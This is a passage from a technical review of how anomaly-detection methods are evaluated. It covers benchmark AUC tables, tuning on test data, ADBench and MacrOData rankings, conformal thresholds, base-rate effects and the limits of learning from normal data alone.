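| Dog | 0.657 | 0.624 | 0.624 | 0.585 |
| Frog | 0.677 | 0.747 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| Horse | 0.673 | 0.626 | 0.626 | 0.551 |
| Ship | 0.759 | 0.749 | 0.751 | 0.742 |
| Truck | 0.731 | 0.759 | 0.760 | 0.589 |
| **CIFAR-10 average** | 0.648 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.555 |
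| **MNIST average** | 0.948 | 0.913 | 0.869 | 0.923 |

The 2018 scores are now mainly of historical interest, since Liznerski and colleagues found in 2022 that CLIP reached an AUC of 0.985 on CIFAR-10 without any training on the task. But later papers still use the 2018 scores as baselines, so it matters how they were produced.

Deep SVDD and the one-class SVM have the same average AUC on CIFAR-10. Deep SVDD did better on seven of the ten classes, mostly by small margins, and the SVM did better on deer, frogs and trucks, by up to 0.07. Ruff and colleagues noticed that images in these three classes have a strong overall structure. Most truck pictures are divided into street and sky, for example, and the deer and frog pictures have similar colours throughout. A method that compares whole images can use this structure, whereas Deep SVDD's network was built to pick out local details.

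AUC depends more on which class is treated as normal than on which of these two methods is used. Deep SVDD's AUC ranges from 0.508 for birds, barely better than guessing, to 0.759 for ships. Reporting only ships and trucks would make all four methods look much more capable.

On MNIST, Deep SVDD's average AUC is 0.035 higher than the SVM's, and more than half of that difference comes from two digits. With 2 as the normal class, Deep SVDD scored 0.917 and the SVM 0.825. With 5 as the normal class, they scored 0.885 and 0.771.

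Random seeds affect single results much more than averages. With airplanes as normal, Deep SVDD's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.041 between seeds. Averaging over ten seeds and ten classes reduces the standard deviation to about 0.002, if the runs are independent. The kernel density estimate involves no randomness, so its standard deviation is zero, but its AUC still depends on which test images are sampled. By a standard approximation, a different sample would typically shift an AUC of 0.65 by just under 0.01.

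### Who chose the kernel width, and with what data

For the one-class SVM, Ruff and colleagues tried ten kernel widths and picked the one that worked best on a labeled random 10% of the test images. They also ran the SVM with $\nu$ at 0.01 and at 0.1 and reported the better result. They acknowledged that this gave the SVM a small supervised advantage. A user with only normal data couldn't choose the settings this way.

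The labels may not have helped the SVM much on CIFAR-10. Ruff and colleagues chose the kernel density estimate's width by how probable it made held-out normal images, which requires no anomalies, and its average AUC was as high as the SVM's. On MNIST, the SVM scored 0.044 higher than the density estimate. The labels or the SVM's optimized weights could explain that gap, and the experiment can't separate the two.

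The isolation forest had no such help. It ran with its default settings, so the comparison put a tuned SVM against an untuned forest.

Other studies suggest that settings can matter a great deal. *Hyperparameter Optimization for Unsupervised Outlier Detection*, by Zhao and Akoglu (2022), describes a way to choose settings for a new dataset from results on older, labelled ones. They report that it improves on the default settings by an average of 58% for the local outlier factor and 66% for the isolation forest. According to *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025), earlier work found that the local outlier factor's performance varied tenfold with the number of neighbours it uses, and deep methods are even more sensitive to their settings.

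There is no agreed way to choose detectors' settings for a comparison. *Anomaly Detection with Score Distribution Discrimination* (2023) tunes its unsupervised baselines on a validation set with labelled anomalies, because this often works better than the defaults. *Are generative deep models for novelty detection truly better?* (2018) ranks the same detectors under three rules for choosing settings, including one that assumes all the labels in the training set are known. Default settings are fairer in that no anomalies are used to choose them, but they may suit one method much better than another.

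### How tuning on the test set inflates a score

Choosing settings by their test AUC raises the reported score even if all the settings are equally good. Suppose a detector has ten settings, each with a true AUC of 0.65, and chance moves each measured AUC by about 0.02. The best of the ten measurements will average about 0.68. If researchers pick the best setting separately for each CIFAR-10 class, the average over the classes will also be about 0.03 too high.

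Choosing one setting for all ten classes inflates the average AUC less than choosing one per class. The expected gain from chance is only about 0.01, because the chance variations partly cancel out in the average. Per-class tuning also benefits more from real differences between settings, which is another reason to distrust it. It affected several results in earlier sections, including DROCC's 0.742 on CIFAR-10. In both cases, the reported AUC describes a detector that nobody could have selected from normal data alone.

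The same applies to choosing when to stop training. Saving a network after every pass through the data gives hundreds of versions to choose from, and their AUCs can differ widely, as they did in the CMS jet experiment.

### Clean or contaminated training data

In the CIFAR-10 test, every training image belongs to the normal class. Many comparisons on tabular data instead leave the anomalies in the training set, unlabelled. This is a different problem, and switching from one to the other can reverse the ranking of two detectors.

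In an extreme example, Szalai and Horváth built an artificial dataset in which the anomalies form a single tight cluster, and ran detectors on the whole dataset at once. The k-nearest neighbours (KNN) detector scores a point by its distance to the k-th closest other point. Its AUC was 0.002, so it ranked almost every anomaly as more normal than almost every normal point. This happened because the anomalies were so close together that they served as each other's neighbours. The local outlier factor had an AUC of 0.365 for a similar reason, while the isolation forest reached 0.956.

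If KNN trained only on the normal points, the anomalies could no longer be each other's nearest neighbors. It should then detect them easily, provided their cluster lies well away from the normal data. A ranking from contaminated data is therefore weak evidence of how KNN and the isolation forest compare as one-class classifiers.

Han, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *ADBench*, measured the effect of contamination on real datasets by duplicating the anomalies in both the training and the test set. If 5% of the training examples are abnormal, having six copies of each anomaly raises their share to 24%. With six copies, the AUC of the typical unsupervised method fell by 16%. The drop must have come from the training data, because repeating every test anomaly equally often leaves the AUC unchanged.

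Two papers can also use the same datasets but different training data. Han and colleagues left anomalies in the training data, whereas *Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection* (2025) reuses their datasets but trains every model on normal data only. Their scores are not comparable, even where the dataset and method names match. The choice also favours some methods over others. *ICLAD* (2026) notes that most deep methods for tabular data assume the training data contains almost no anomalies.

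### Pixels, features and scaling

Ruff and colleagues gave Deep SVDD the full images, but for the SVM, the density estimate and the isolation forest they compressed the images with PCA, keeping 95% of the variance. Deep SVDD also started from the weights of a trained autoencoder. Because of these differences in setup, the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference in results on MNIST came from the spherical objective.

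A detector that uses features from a pretrained network has an advantage because that network was trained on many other kinds of image. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection*, a benchmark by Yao, Hou and colleagues (2026), gives every method the same features for each type of data, because the choice of features changes the methods' ranking.

ADBench also includes CIFAR-10, but as features from a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet. Han and colleagues reduced the abnormal classes to 5% of the data, whereas they make up 90% of the test set in the 2018 protocol. The smaller share doesn't directly change the AUC, but the features and the anomalies left in the training set do. A CIFAR-10 AUC from ADBench is therefore a different measurement from those in the table above.

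For tabular data, researchers also have to decide how to scale the features. If one feature is a length in kilometres and another is a weight in grams, the weights will be far larger numbers, so the lengths will have little effect on a distance-based method such as KNN. Szalai and Horváth subtracted each feature's median and divided by its typical deviation from the median, since a few extreme values hardly affect either. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) uses the mean and standard deviation, which extreme values can distort.

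The isolation forest doesn't depend on units, so it should score about the same with either kind of scaling. Its average AUC on the ADBench collection was 0.763 in Szalai and Horváth's comparison and 0.762 in *Witnesses Explain Anomalies*, which helps confirm that the two studies ran the same test. This agreement doesn't show how much scaling matters for distance-based methods, because Szalai and Horváth ran those only on the smaller datasets.

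### ADBench and the missing winner

Han and colleagues built ADBench to replace comparisons on a few chosen datasets with one large, uniform test. It covers 30 detection methods, 14 of them unsupervised, and 57 datasets, from medical records and fraud to images and text. They trained on 70% of each dataset, tested on the other 30%, and kept the share of anomalies the same in both parts. They used each method's default settings and averaged the results of three repetitions.

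Han and colleagues ranked the methods on each dataset, averaged the ranks, and tested every pair for a significant difference, correcting for the number of tests. No unsupervised method was significantly better than all the rest. Deep SVDD did worse than the older, simpler methods, which they attributed to the difficulty of training and tuning neural networks without labels.

A uniform test can also overturn earlier claims. *A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2022) found inconsistencies in the published results of twelve popular methods. It retested all twelve under one protocol on five tabular datasets, and some methods that had previously outperformed others did less well.

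The lack of an overall winner on ADBench has a partial explanation in the kinds of anomaly. Han and colleagues fitted models to the normal data from real datasets and used them to generate four artificial kinds:

| Kind of anomaly | How it differs from normal data | Best unsupervised method |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Scattered more widely around the normal clusters | Local outlier factor |
| Global | Spread evenly over a box slightly larger than the data | KNN |
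| Dependency | Ordinary values for each feature, but without the usual relationships between features | KNN |
| Clustered | Grouped together at a distance from the normal data | One-class SVM |

The local outlier factor was significantly better than every other unsupervised method on local anomalies, but it did badly on clustered ones. A real dataset usually mixes several kinds of anomaly in unknown proportions, so the ranking of detectors on it depends partly on the mixture. An engineer who expects one kind of fault may learn more from these four rankings than from the overall one.

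### Forty times as many datasets

With only 57 datasets, variation between datasets can hide real differences between methods. Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,446 datasets in *MacrOData*, which makes the uncertainty in an average about six and a half times smaller.

The collection has three parts. OddBench contains 790 datasets with real anomalies, such as fraud and equipment failures. OvRBench contains 856 one-versus-rest tests, in which the largest class of a dataset counts as normal and examples from the other classes serve as anomalies, making up 5% to 20% of the data. SynBench contains 800 artificial datasets. Unlike ADBench, all three provide clean training data, consisting of half the normal examples. The other half and all the anomalies form the test set.

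Ding and colleagues argue that ADBench is a poor guide for other reasons. It includes near-duplicate datasets, which count twice in an average, and some so easy or so hard that they barely distinguish between methods. The Wine dataset has only ten anomalies. They also conclude that ADBench's anomalies tend to resemble Gaussian noise and stand out in many features at once, which would explain why plain KNN does so well on it. However, they inferred this from the kinds of method that succeed on ADBench, without examining the anomalies themselves.

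They compared 14 methods on their own collection, mainly by AUPR, and this time found significant differences. OutFormer had the best average rank, 4.84, and was significantly better than every other method. It is a foundation model, a network trained in advance on a large number of artificial datasets. Given some normal examples from a new dataset, it can score further inputs without any additional training. The older methods ranked as follows, where 1 would mean first place on every dataset:

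| Method | OddBench | OvRBench | SynBench | All datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of Gaussian mixtures | 5.83 | 5.57 | 3.40 | 4.88 |
| Local outlier factor | 6.86 | 6.97 | 4.92 | 6.20 |
| KNN | 6.76 | 6.51 | 6.77 | 6.68 |
| One-class SVM | 6.42 | 6.97 | 10.77 | 8.15 |
| Isolation forest | 8.43 | 7.99 | 12.02 | 9.56 |

The one-class SVM ranked tenth of the 14 methods overall but fifth on the real anomalies in OddBench. Its low overall rank is mostly due to the artificial datasets, which make up about a third of the total.

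Ding and colleagues' choice of settings also put the one-class SVM at a disadvantage. They averaged each method's results over a range of settings instead of tuning it, which avoids using test anomalies but makes the result depend on the range. Four of the SVM's 16 settings used a linear kernel, which leaves the acceptance region unbounded. Another eight fixed $\gamma$ at 0.1 or 1, regardless of how many features the dataset had. Only the remaining four used the common default that adjusts $\gamma$ to the data. A careful user would probably get better results from a one-class SVM than this average suggests.

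The isolation forest's settings can't explain its twelfth place, because it is much less sensitive to them. In *Witnesses Explain Anomalies*, it had the second-highest average AUC of 17 methods on the ADBench datasets. Part of the difference may come from the clean training data, since the forest benefits from having anomalies present when it builds its trees. Ding and colleagues also used different datasets and a different main measure, which may contribute too.

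Whether one detector beats all the others can depend on the measure. On OddBench, OutFormer was significantly better than every other method by AUPR, but by AUC it was no better than a variant of KNN that averages the squared distances to several neighbours.

The best method on average is also not the best on every dataset. OutFormer's average rank was 1.34 on artificial data made from Gaussian clusters, but 6.76 on data where the anomalies break a causal link between features. Ding and colleagues attribute such differences to how well a dataset matches a method's assumptions or, for a foundation model, the artificial data it was trained on.

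### An 18-year-old baseline and a very small lead

Szalai and Horváth compared their method, RIFT, with ten others on the older part of ADBench. They fixed RIFT's settings in advance, ran the others with their software defaults, gave every method the same scaled data, and used ten seeds. The table shows average AUCs on the datasets with at most 20,000 examples and 500 features.

| Method | Average AUC |
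|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.756 |
| RIFT, exact version | 0.753 |
| RIFT, ensemble version | 0.752 |
| KNN | 0.748 |
| One-class SVM | 0.734 |
| PCA | 0.721 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.648 |

The isolation forest, from 2008, still has a marginally higher average AUC than exact RIFT, but without one dataset the two averages would be practically the same. On that dataset, a set of handwritten digits called optdigits, the forest scored 0.722 and exact RIFT 0.600. On the full collection, which includes the larger datasets, the ensemble version of RIFT scored 0.7634 and the forest 0.7632. Szalai and Horváth call the two statistically indistinguishable.

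The forest's results also varied between seeds by about 2% of their average, or 0.017. That is several times its lead of 0.004 over RIFT in average AUC, so a comparison with one seed could have put either method first. The ensemble version of RIFT varied by only about 0.1%. This consistency may matter more than the forest's lead to a user who trains a detector once and then relies on it.

The averages also hide large differences between datasets. On the letter dataset, KNN scored 0.901 and the forest only 0.636. On yeast, all the methods scored below 0.5, which means the examples labelled abnormal look more typical than the rest. Datasets like yeast add little to a comparison of detectors, because a higher score there may only mean that a method is closer to random guessing.

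Tuning could easily have changed the result of the RIFT comparison. On a mammography dataset, RIFT's ensemble version had an AUC of 0.859 with its default of 256 examples per tree and 0.914 with only four. Szalai and Horváth think the smaller samples break up tight groups of anomalies that would otherwise look normal. On satellite data, the same change lowered the AUC from 0.677 to 0.611. Szalai and Horváth kept the default. Choosing the sample size for each dataset by its AUC would have raised RIFT's average, perhaps above the forest's, but would have required labelled anomalies.

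Niimi's comparison of energy and reconstruction scores also shows how unreliable a single run can be. On the bank data, the standard error of the Boltzmann machine's AUC was 0.009 over the 20 runs, so a single run typically differed from the average by about 0.04. The isolation forest's average AUC was 0.010 higher than the one-class SVM's, but its runs varied by about 0.018.

### Vibrations from two machine tools

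*Spectrogram-Based CNN Autoencoder for One-Class Anomaly Detection in Machining Vibration Signals* (Zeleny and Gawron, 2026) shows how a ranking of detectors can reverse between two similar applications. The study is about broaching, in which a long toothed tool cuts the inside of a gear in a single stroke. Zeleny and Gawron recorded vibrations in three directions over about 10,000 strokes and turned each recording into an image showing how strong each frequency was at each moment. About 1% of the strokes were abnormal.

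Zeleny and Gawron trained every method on 5,000 normal strokes from an earlier period and tested on strokes from a later one, after tool changes and wear. This is a harder and more realistic test than a random split, because the normal data themselves had changed. They repeated the comparison on a public dataset from turning, in which a cutting tool shapes a rotating workpiece. The table gives AUPRs, and the chance level on the broaching data is about 0.01.

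| Method | Broaching | Turning |
|---|---|---|
| PCA reconstruction error | 0.982 | 0.724 |
| One-class SVM | 0.838 | 0.754 |
| Isolation forest | 0.641 | 0.882 |
| Autoencoder, average squared error | 0.593 | 0.788 |

PCA came first on the broaching data and last on the turning data, while the isolation forest went from third to first. But the turning results are uncertain, because they are averages over five groups of machining runs and the standard deviation between groups (0.14 to 0.22) was as large as the differences between the methods. Zeleny and Gawron also labelled the turning data by looking for certain frequency patterns in the same vibrations that the detectors received, so the labels weren't independent of the inputs.

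The methods also received different inputs. PCA and the autoencoder got the complete images, while the SVM and the isolation forest got summary statistics computed from them. PCA's lead on the broaching data may therefore come from details missing from those statistics.

The method for turning the autoencoder's errors into a score affected the results more than the choice between many of the detectors. The abnormal vibrations were short, so averaging the error over a whole stroke diluted them. When Zeleny and Gawron divided each image into seven time segments and used only the segment with the largest error, the autoencoder's AUPR rose from 0.593 to 0.979. They used labelled validation data to choose the number of segments. A similar score did not improve results on the turning data.

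The broaching test set also contained few anomalies. The published detection rates are all multiples of 1/22, which suggests that there were only 22 abnormal strokes. The difference between the AUCs of 0.982 for PCA and 0.979 for the segmented autoencoder is therefore negligible.

Both methods ranked the strokes almost perfectly, but an operator also needs a threshold. Zeleny and Gawron set one for each method using the labelled validation data. With these thresholds, PCA raised no false alarms but missed 6 of the 22 abnormal strokes. A five-segment version of the autoencoder had a lower AUPR, 0.945, but missed only 2 of them and raised 2 false alarms.

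## What a high AUC does not show about the boundary

AUC measures how well a detector ranks the test anomalies above the normal inputs. It doesn't depend on how the detector scores inputs unlike any in the test set. A detector with an open boundary can therefore have a higher AUC than one with a closed boundary.

### An open detector with the higher AUC

Suppose the normal data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the test anomalies follow a Gaussian with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. One detector uses the input $x$ as its anomaly score. For any threshold, it accepts every value below that threshold, so its acceptance region is unbounded. A second detector uses $|x|$ as its score and accepts a bounded interval around 0.

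Let $A$ be a random anomaly and $N$ a random normal input. Their difference is Gaussian with mean 3 and variance 2, so the open detector's AUC is

$$P(A-N>0)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{3}{\sqrt2}\right)=0.983$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below $z$. The closed detector ranks the pair correctly when $|A|>|N|$, which happens exactly when $A-N$ and $A+N$ have the same sign. These two quantities are independent here, and both have mean 3 and variance 2, so the closed detector's AUC is

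$$0.983^2+0.017^2=0.967$$

The open detector has the higher AUC, and a larger test set would confirm this. With these anomalies, $x$ is the best possible score, because a higher input is always more likely to be abnormal. Half of the closed detector's false alarms fall on the left side, where the test set has almost no anomalies.

If half the anomalies are at −3 instead, the open detector ranks those below normal inputs 98.3% of the time, so its AUC on them is 0.017 and its overall AUC falls to 0.50. The closed detector scores anomalies on both sides the same way, so its AUC stays at 0.967.

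The closed detector has the higher AUC once more than 1.7% of the anomalies are at −3. If the true share were just above 1.7%, a random sample of 50 anomalies would include none at −3 more than 40% of the time.

A closed detector can also become open without a visible change in AUC. If the second detector scored every input below −10 as 0, its AUC on anomalies around 3 would be the same to many decimal places, but it would accept an infinite range of inputs.

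Image benchmarks also leave large regions of the input space untested. Salehi and colleagues point out that one-versus-rest tests leave out images from other datasets, which could also be outliers. A ship detector may be tested on trucks and frogs but never on an X-ray. Adding more datasets helps, but Ruff and colleagues note that anomalies, unlike normal data, need not be concentrated in any region and can be unbounded. Certified AUC accounts for small changes to the test inputs, so it covers only their immediate surroundings.

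### From a score to a threshold

AUC combines the results at all thresholds, but a detector in use needs a single threshold. In *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) write that practitioners often choose this threshold by intuition or by looking at the scores, so they can't tell how often the detector will flag normal inputs by mistake.

The obvious remedy is to use a quantile of held-out normal scores. For a false alarm rate of about 5%, the user sets the threshold at the value that 5% of those scores exceed. Conformal anomaly detection refines this so that the guarantee holds exactly even for small samples:

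1. Split the normal data into a training set and a calibration set of $n$ examples.
2. Train the detector on the training set only.
3. Compute the anomaly scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ of the calibration examples.
4. For a new input $x$ with score $s(x)$, compute the conformal p-value

$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i:s_i\ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

5. Flag the input if $p(x)\le\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the false alarm rate the user will tolerate.

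With 199 calibration examples, three of which score at least as high as the new input, the p-value is 4/200, or 0.02. The detector flags the input at $\alpha=0.05$, which sets the threshold at the tenth-highest calibration score.

Under this rule, a normal input has at most a 5% chance of causing a false alarm, because its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking and only the top ten lead to an alarm. This holds for any detector and any distribution of normal data, as long as the data are exchangeable, which means that swapping the new input with a calibration example would not change the probabilities. Tool wear like that in Zeleny and Gawron's vibration data breaks this assumption, because later normal strokes differ from earlier ones.

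The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets, as *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) emphasizes. With 199 calibration examples, the actual false alarm rate has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points across calibration sets. With 1,999 examples, it is 0.5 points. A company that uses one calibration set for years may therefore have a false alarm rate above 5% the whole time. To address this, Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%.

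Neither version limits how many anomalies the detector misses. A detector that assigns scores at random also gets valid p-values, and at $\alpha=0.05$ it catches only about 5% of anomalies. The open detector from the Gaussian example has the same guarantee as the closed one, yet it gives an input of −1,000,000 a p-value of 1, the most normal value possible.

### How many alarms are real

When anomalies are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false alarm rate is low. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is abnormal, and a detector catches 90% of anomalies with a false alarm rate of 1%. Among 100,000 inputs, 100 are abnormal and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 normal inputs. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, about 8%, are real.

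In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is abnormal, $d$ is the share of anomalies caught and $f$ is the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real (the precision) is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

For half the alarms to be real in this example, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09%.

The open detector's AUC of 0.983 does not reveal this problem. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it catches 75% of the anomalies around 3, but if 1 input in 1,000 is abnormal, only 7% of its alarms are real. Raising the threshold until half of its alarms are real reduces the share of anomalies it catches to 35%.

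Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same calculation for a small computer network. He assumed a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 were abnormal. If a detector caught every abnormal record and raised one false alarm per 100,000 normal records, two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it caught a more realistic 70% of abnormal records, 58% of its alarms would be real. At one false alarm per 1,000 normal records, only about 2% of alarms would be real even if the detector caught every abnormal record, and Axelsson expected that nobody would keep responding to the alarms.

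More than two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most learned intrusion detectors still had false alarm rates around 1 in 100, though rare exceptions reached 1 in 1,000. With Axelsson's proportions, a rate of 1 in 100 means that at most 0.2% of alarms are real.

### Limiting the share of false alarms

A user can also limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values of a batch of $m$ inputs from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ at which the p-value is at most $\alpha k/m$, and flags the first $k$ inputs. With p-values of 0.001, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.3 and a limit of $\alpha=0.1$, the cut-offs are 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1, so it flags the first three inputs.

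Conformal p-values all depend on the same calibration set. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that if the calibration scores happen to be low, every new input gets a smaller p-value. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still keeps the false discovery rate below the limit on average.

The false discovery limit can greatly reduce the number of anomalies found. In *Beyond Validity*, Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) simulated batches of 1,000 inputs, including 20 anomalies, from the same pair of Gaussians, with means 0 and 3. With a limit of 10% and 10,000 calibration examples, the procedure found 46.7% of the anomalies. Knowing the distribution of normal scores exactly would have raised this only to 47.5%, so more calibration data would hardly help. Finding many more anomalies at the same limit would require a score that better separates normal inputs from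 anomalies.

In other cases, the obstacle is the size of the calibration set. With 1,000 calibration examples, no p-value can be lower than 1/1,001. In a batch of 1,000 inputs with a 10% limit, the procedure must therefore flag either at least ten inputs or none. If a batch contains ten anomalies that all score above every normal input, the procedure finds all ten. If it contains only five, the procedure finds them about 3% of the time, however good the detector is.

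Using the stricter p-values can reduce detection even more. In another simulation with the two Gaussians and 1,000 calibration examples, switching to p-values valid for 90% of calibration sets reduced the share of anomalies found from 55.7% to 0.1%. With 5,000 examples, the share fell from 60.8% to 48.1%. However, the stricter p-values control the false discovery rate more reliably. With ordinary p-values and 1,000 examples, the rate exceeded the limit for 31% of calibration sets, compared with at most 2% for the stricter ones.

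### Two detectors with the same AUC

Detectors with the same AUC can score differently on other measures, and which one scores better may depend on the measure. Hennhöfer and Preisach compared two score distributions that both have an AUC of 0.9. At a false alarm rate of $u$, detector A catches a share $1-(1-u)^9$ of the anomalies, and detector B catches $u^{1/9}$. The first five rows of the table follow from these formulas, assuming 5% of inputs are abnormal for the measures that depend on that share. The last row comes from their simulation, with 1,000 calibration examples.

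| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Anomalies caught at 0.5% false alarms | 4% | 56% |
| False alarm rate at 95% detection | 28% | 63% |
| AUPR | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Best-threshold F1 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Anomalies found with a 10% false discovery limit | 0.02% | 49.5% |

Detector B gives about half of the anomalies extremely high scores but catches the last few only at a high false alarm rate. Detector A catches few anomalies at low false alarm rates but needs fewer false alarms than B to catch nearly all of them. B is therefore far better for an operator who can check only a few alarms, while A is better for a screening programme that must catch 95% of cases and can check more than a quarter of all healthy people.

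A therefore has the better false alarm rate at 95% detection, often written FPR95, while B has the better AUPR and F1. Papers on OOD detection, however, often treat normal inputs as the positive class, which makes FPR95 the miss rate when the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs. Under that definition, FPR95 is 63% for A and 28% for B, so B does better.

AUPR emphasizes the top of the ranking, which is what matters when anomalies are rare, but its value depends on how common anomalies are in the test set. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and recall for rare threats, but warns that they mislead if the test set contains too many threats. In the one-versus-rest test on CIFAR-10, 90% of the test images are abnormal, so precision there is a poor guide to precision in an application where 1 input in 1,000 is abnormal.

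The same paper suggests computing AUC only up to false alarm rates that operators could handle. The right range depends on the application. Tax's range of 5% to 50%, for instance, would exclude every rate at which a detector could be useful when only 1 in 1,000 inputs is an anomaly.

### Why best-threshold F1 flatters a detector

F1, which combines precision and recall, depends on the threshold. Many comparisons report the highest F1 over all thresholds, and finding it requires the test labels. Choosing the threshold this way raises the score even for a detector that ranks inputs at random.

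In a test set of ten normal inputs and one anomaly, if the anomaly has the $r$-th highest score, the threshold that maximizes F1 flags the top $r$ inputs and gives an F1 of $2/(r+1)$. With a random ranking, every $r$ from 1 to 11 is equally likely, and this maximum F1 averages 0.38. A user who decides in advance how many inputs to flag can expect an F1 of at most 0.17 from the same random scores. The gap shrinks as the number of anomalies grows, but many real test sets have only a few dozen anomalies.

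Even a useless score can also get a high F1 when anomalies are common. In the CIFAR-10 test, flagging every image gives a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.947. Any score can reach at least this F1 if the threshold is chosen to maximize it. When 5% of inputs are abnormal, flagging everything gives an F1 of only 0.095.

AUPR, FPR95 and F1 depend on which anomalies are in the test, as AUC does. When the anomalies lie only around 3, the open detector scores better than the closed one on all of these metrics, because it catches more of the anomalies at any false alarm rate.

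### Measuring tightness without anomalies

Mass-volume curves measure the acceptance region directly. For each share of the normal data, the curve gives the volume of the region a detector accepts when its threshold lets through that share. A lower curve means a tighter boundary. Clémençon and Thomas (2017), in *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking*, show that the best possible curve comes from scores that rank inputs as more abnormal where the normal data is less dense. For every share, the ideal detector therefore accepts the minimum-volume set, which is the smallest region containing that share of the normal data.

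In the Gaussian example, the closed detector needs an interval of length 1.35 to hold 50% of the normal data, 3.29 to hold 90% and 3.92 to hold 95%. The open detector's region is infinitely long at all three levels. If all inputs must lie between −10 and 10, the open region's lengths are 10.0, 11.3 and 11.6. The closed detector therefore has the better mass-volume curve, which can be computed without anomalies.

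Infinite volumes are awkward to compare, and even a good detector's curve goes to infinity as the share approaches 100% if the normal data have no hard limit. *On Anomaly Ranking and Excess-Mass Curves* (2015) proposes an alternative that charges a price $t$ for each unit of volume. The excess mass at price $t$ is the largest value of

$$P(C)-t\,\mathrm{vol}(C)$$

over the regions $C$ that the detector can accept at its various thresholds. Here a higher curve is better. At a price of 0.1, the closed detector does best with the interval from −1.66 to 1.66, which holds 90% of the data and has an excess mass of 0.57. The open detector can't afford any half-line, so its best choice is to accept nothing, with an excess mass of 0. Subtracting this quantity from 1 gives the false alarm rate plus $t$ times the volume, the kind of sum that Steinwart and colleagues proposed for ranking detectors.

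Both curves require the volume of the accepted region, and scattering random points is a very slow way to estimate it in many dimensions. Estimating the volume to within about 10% requires about 100 points to land in the region. For the largest ball that fits inside a twenty-dimensional box, this means scattering about 4 billion points in the box. The method is infeasible for images with hundreds of pixels.

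The curves also have the other limitations of volume as a measure. They depend on the units, and in the Gaussian example the closed detector would score better on them even if every future anomaly were around 3.

### What normal data can reveal about misses

Without some assumption about anomalies, no method can estimate the miss rate from normal data. Any detector that accepts some inputs and rejects others will miss 100% of future anomalies if they all fall inside its acceptance region and 0% if they all fall outside. The normal data are the same in both cases, so any estimate based on them will be wrong by at least 50 percentage points in one of the two.

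Some failures can be predicted without testing on anomalies. Hennhöfer and Preisach point out that the sizes of the calibration set and batch can rule out useful detection, as in the batch with five anomalies. But a detector that passes this check may still find nothing.

Unlabelled inputs from actual use can help if the user knows the share of anomalies among them, $\pi$. If the detector flags a share $r$ of these inputs and has a false alarm rate of $f$, its miss rate is

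$$1-\frac{r-(1-\pi)f}{\pi}$$

Dividing by $\pi$ magnifies every error. When 1 input in 1,000 is abnormal, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the false alarm rate shifts the estimated miss rate by about 100 percentage points. The formula is therefore useful only when anomalies are fairly common or the other quantities are known very precisely.

If we assume something about where anomalies can fall, we can use the volume that a detector accepts to bound its miss rate. Suppose all inputs lie in a box, and the density of anomalies is nowhere more than $b$ times the uniform density. The miss rate is then at most $b$ times the share of the box that the detector accepts. Setting $b=1$ gives Tax's assumption that anomalies are spread evenly. In the box from −10 to 10, the interval that holds 95% of the normal data takes up 19.6% of the space, so with $b=2$ the detector misses at most 39.2% of anomalies.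 However, the user can't determine $b$ from normal data.

### When out-of-distribution detection is learnable

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask when more normal data is guaranteed to lead to a good detector. They specify a collection of possible situations, each with one distribution for normal data and one for abnormal data. They call OOD detection learnable for that collection if one algorithm, trained only on normal data, approaches the best result its model allows in every situation, at a rate that doesn't depend on the situation.

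Out-of-distribution detection is not learnable if any pair of normal and anomaly distributions is possible, whether one measures errors or AUC. In the example of the two Gaussians, the best score is $x$ if the anomalies are around 3 and $-x$ if they are around −3, and each reaches an AUC of 0.983. The normal data are identical in both cases, so an algorithm trained only on them can't determine which score to use. No single score can average more than 0.967 over the two cases, so even with unlimited normal data, the average AUC would be at least 0.016 below the best achievable in each case. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable under AUC only if there is no conflict of this kind.

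The conflict in the example arises because the normal and abnormal distributions overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that even without overlap, neural networks of a fixed size can't learn the task for every pair of distributions if the number of possible inputs is infinite. A large enough network can when the number is finite, as it is for digital images, but there are about $10^{1888}$ possible MNIST-sized images with 256 grey levels. For one-class problems, the theorem also requires a model that can represent almost every division of the inputs into normal and abnormal, so it offers no practical guarantee.

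Fang and colleagues get a more useful result by limiting the densities. They mix normal and abnormal data in equal parts and require the mixture's density to stay between two fixed positive bounds over a region of finite size. If the model can also represent a perfect detector and isn't too flexible, the task is learnable under either measure. The upper bound prevents anomalies from crowding into a small gap that the detector wrongly accepts. The lower bound means every part of the region contains normal or abnormal data, so normal data can't be so sparse anywhere that the training sample misses them.

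### What a known gap makes possible

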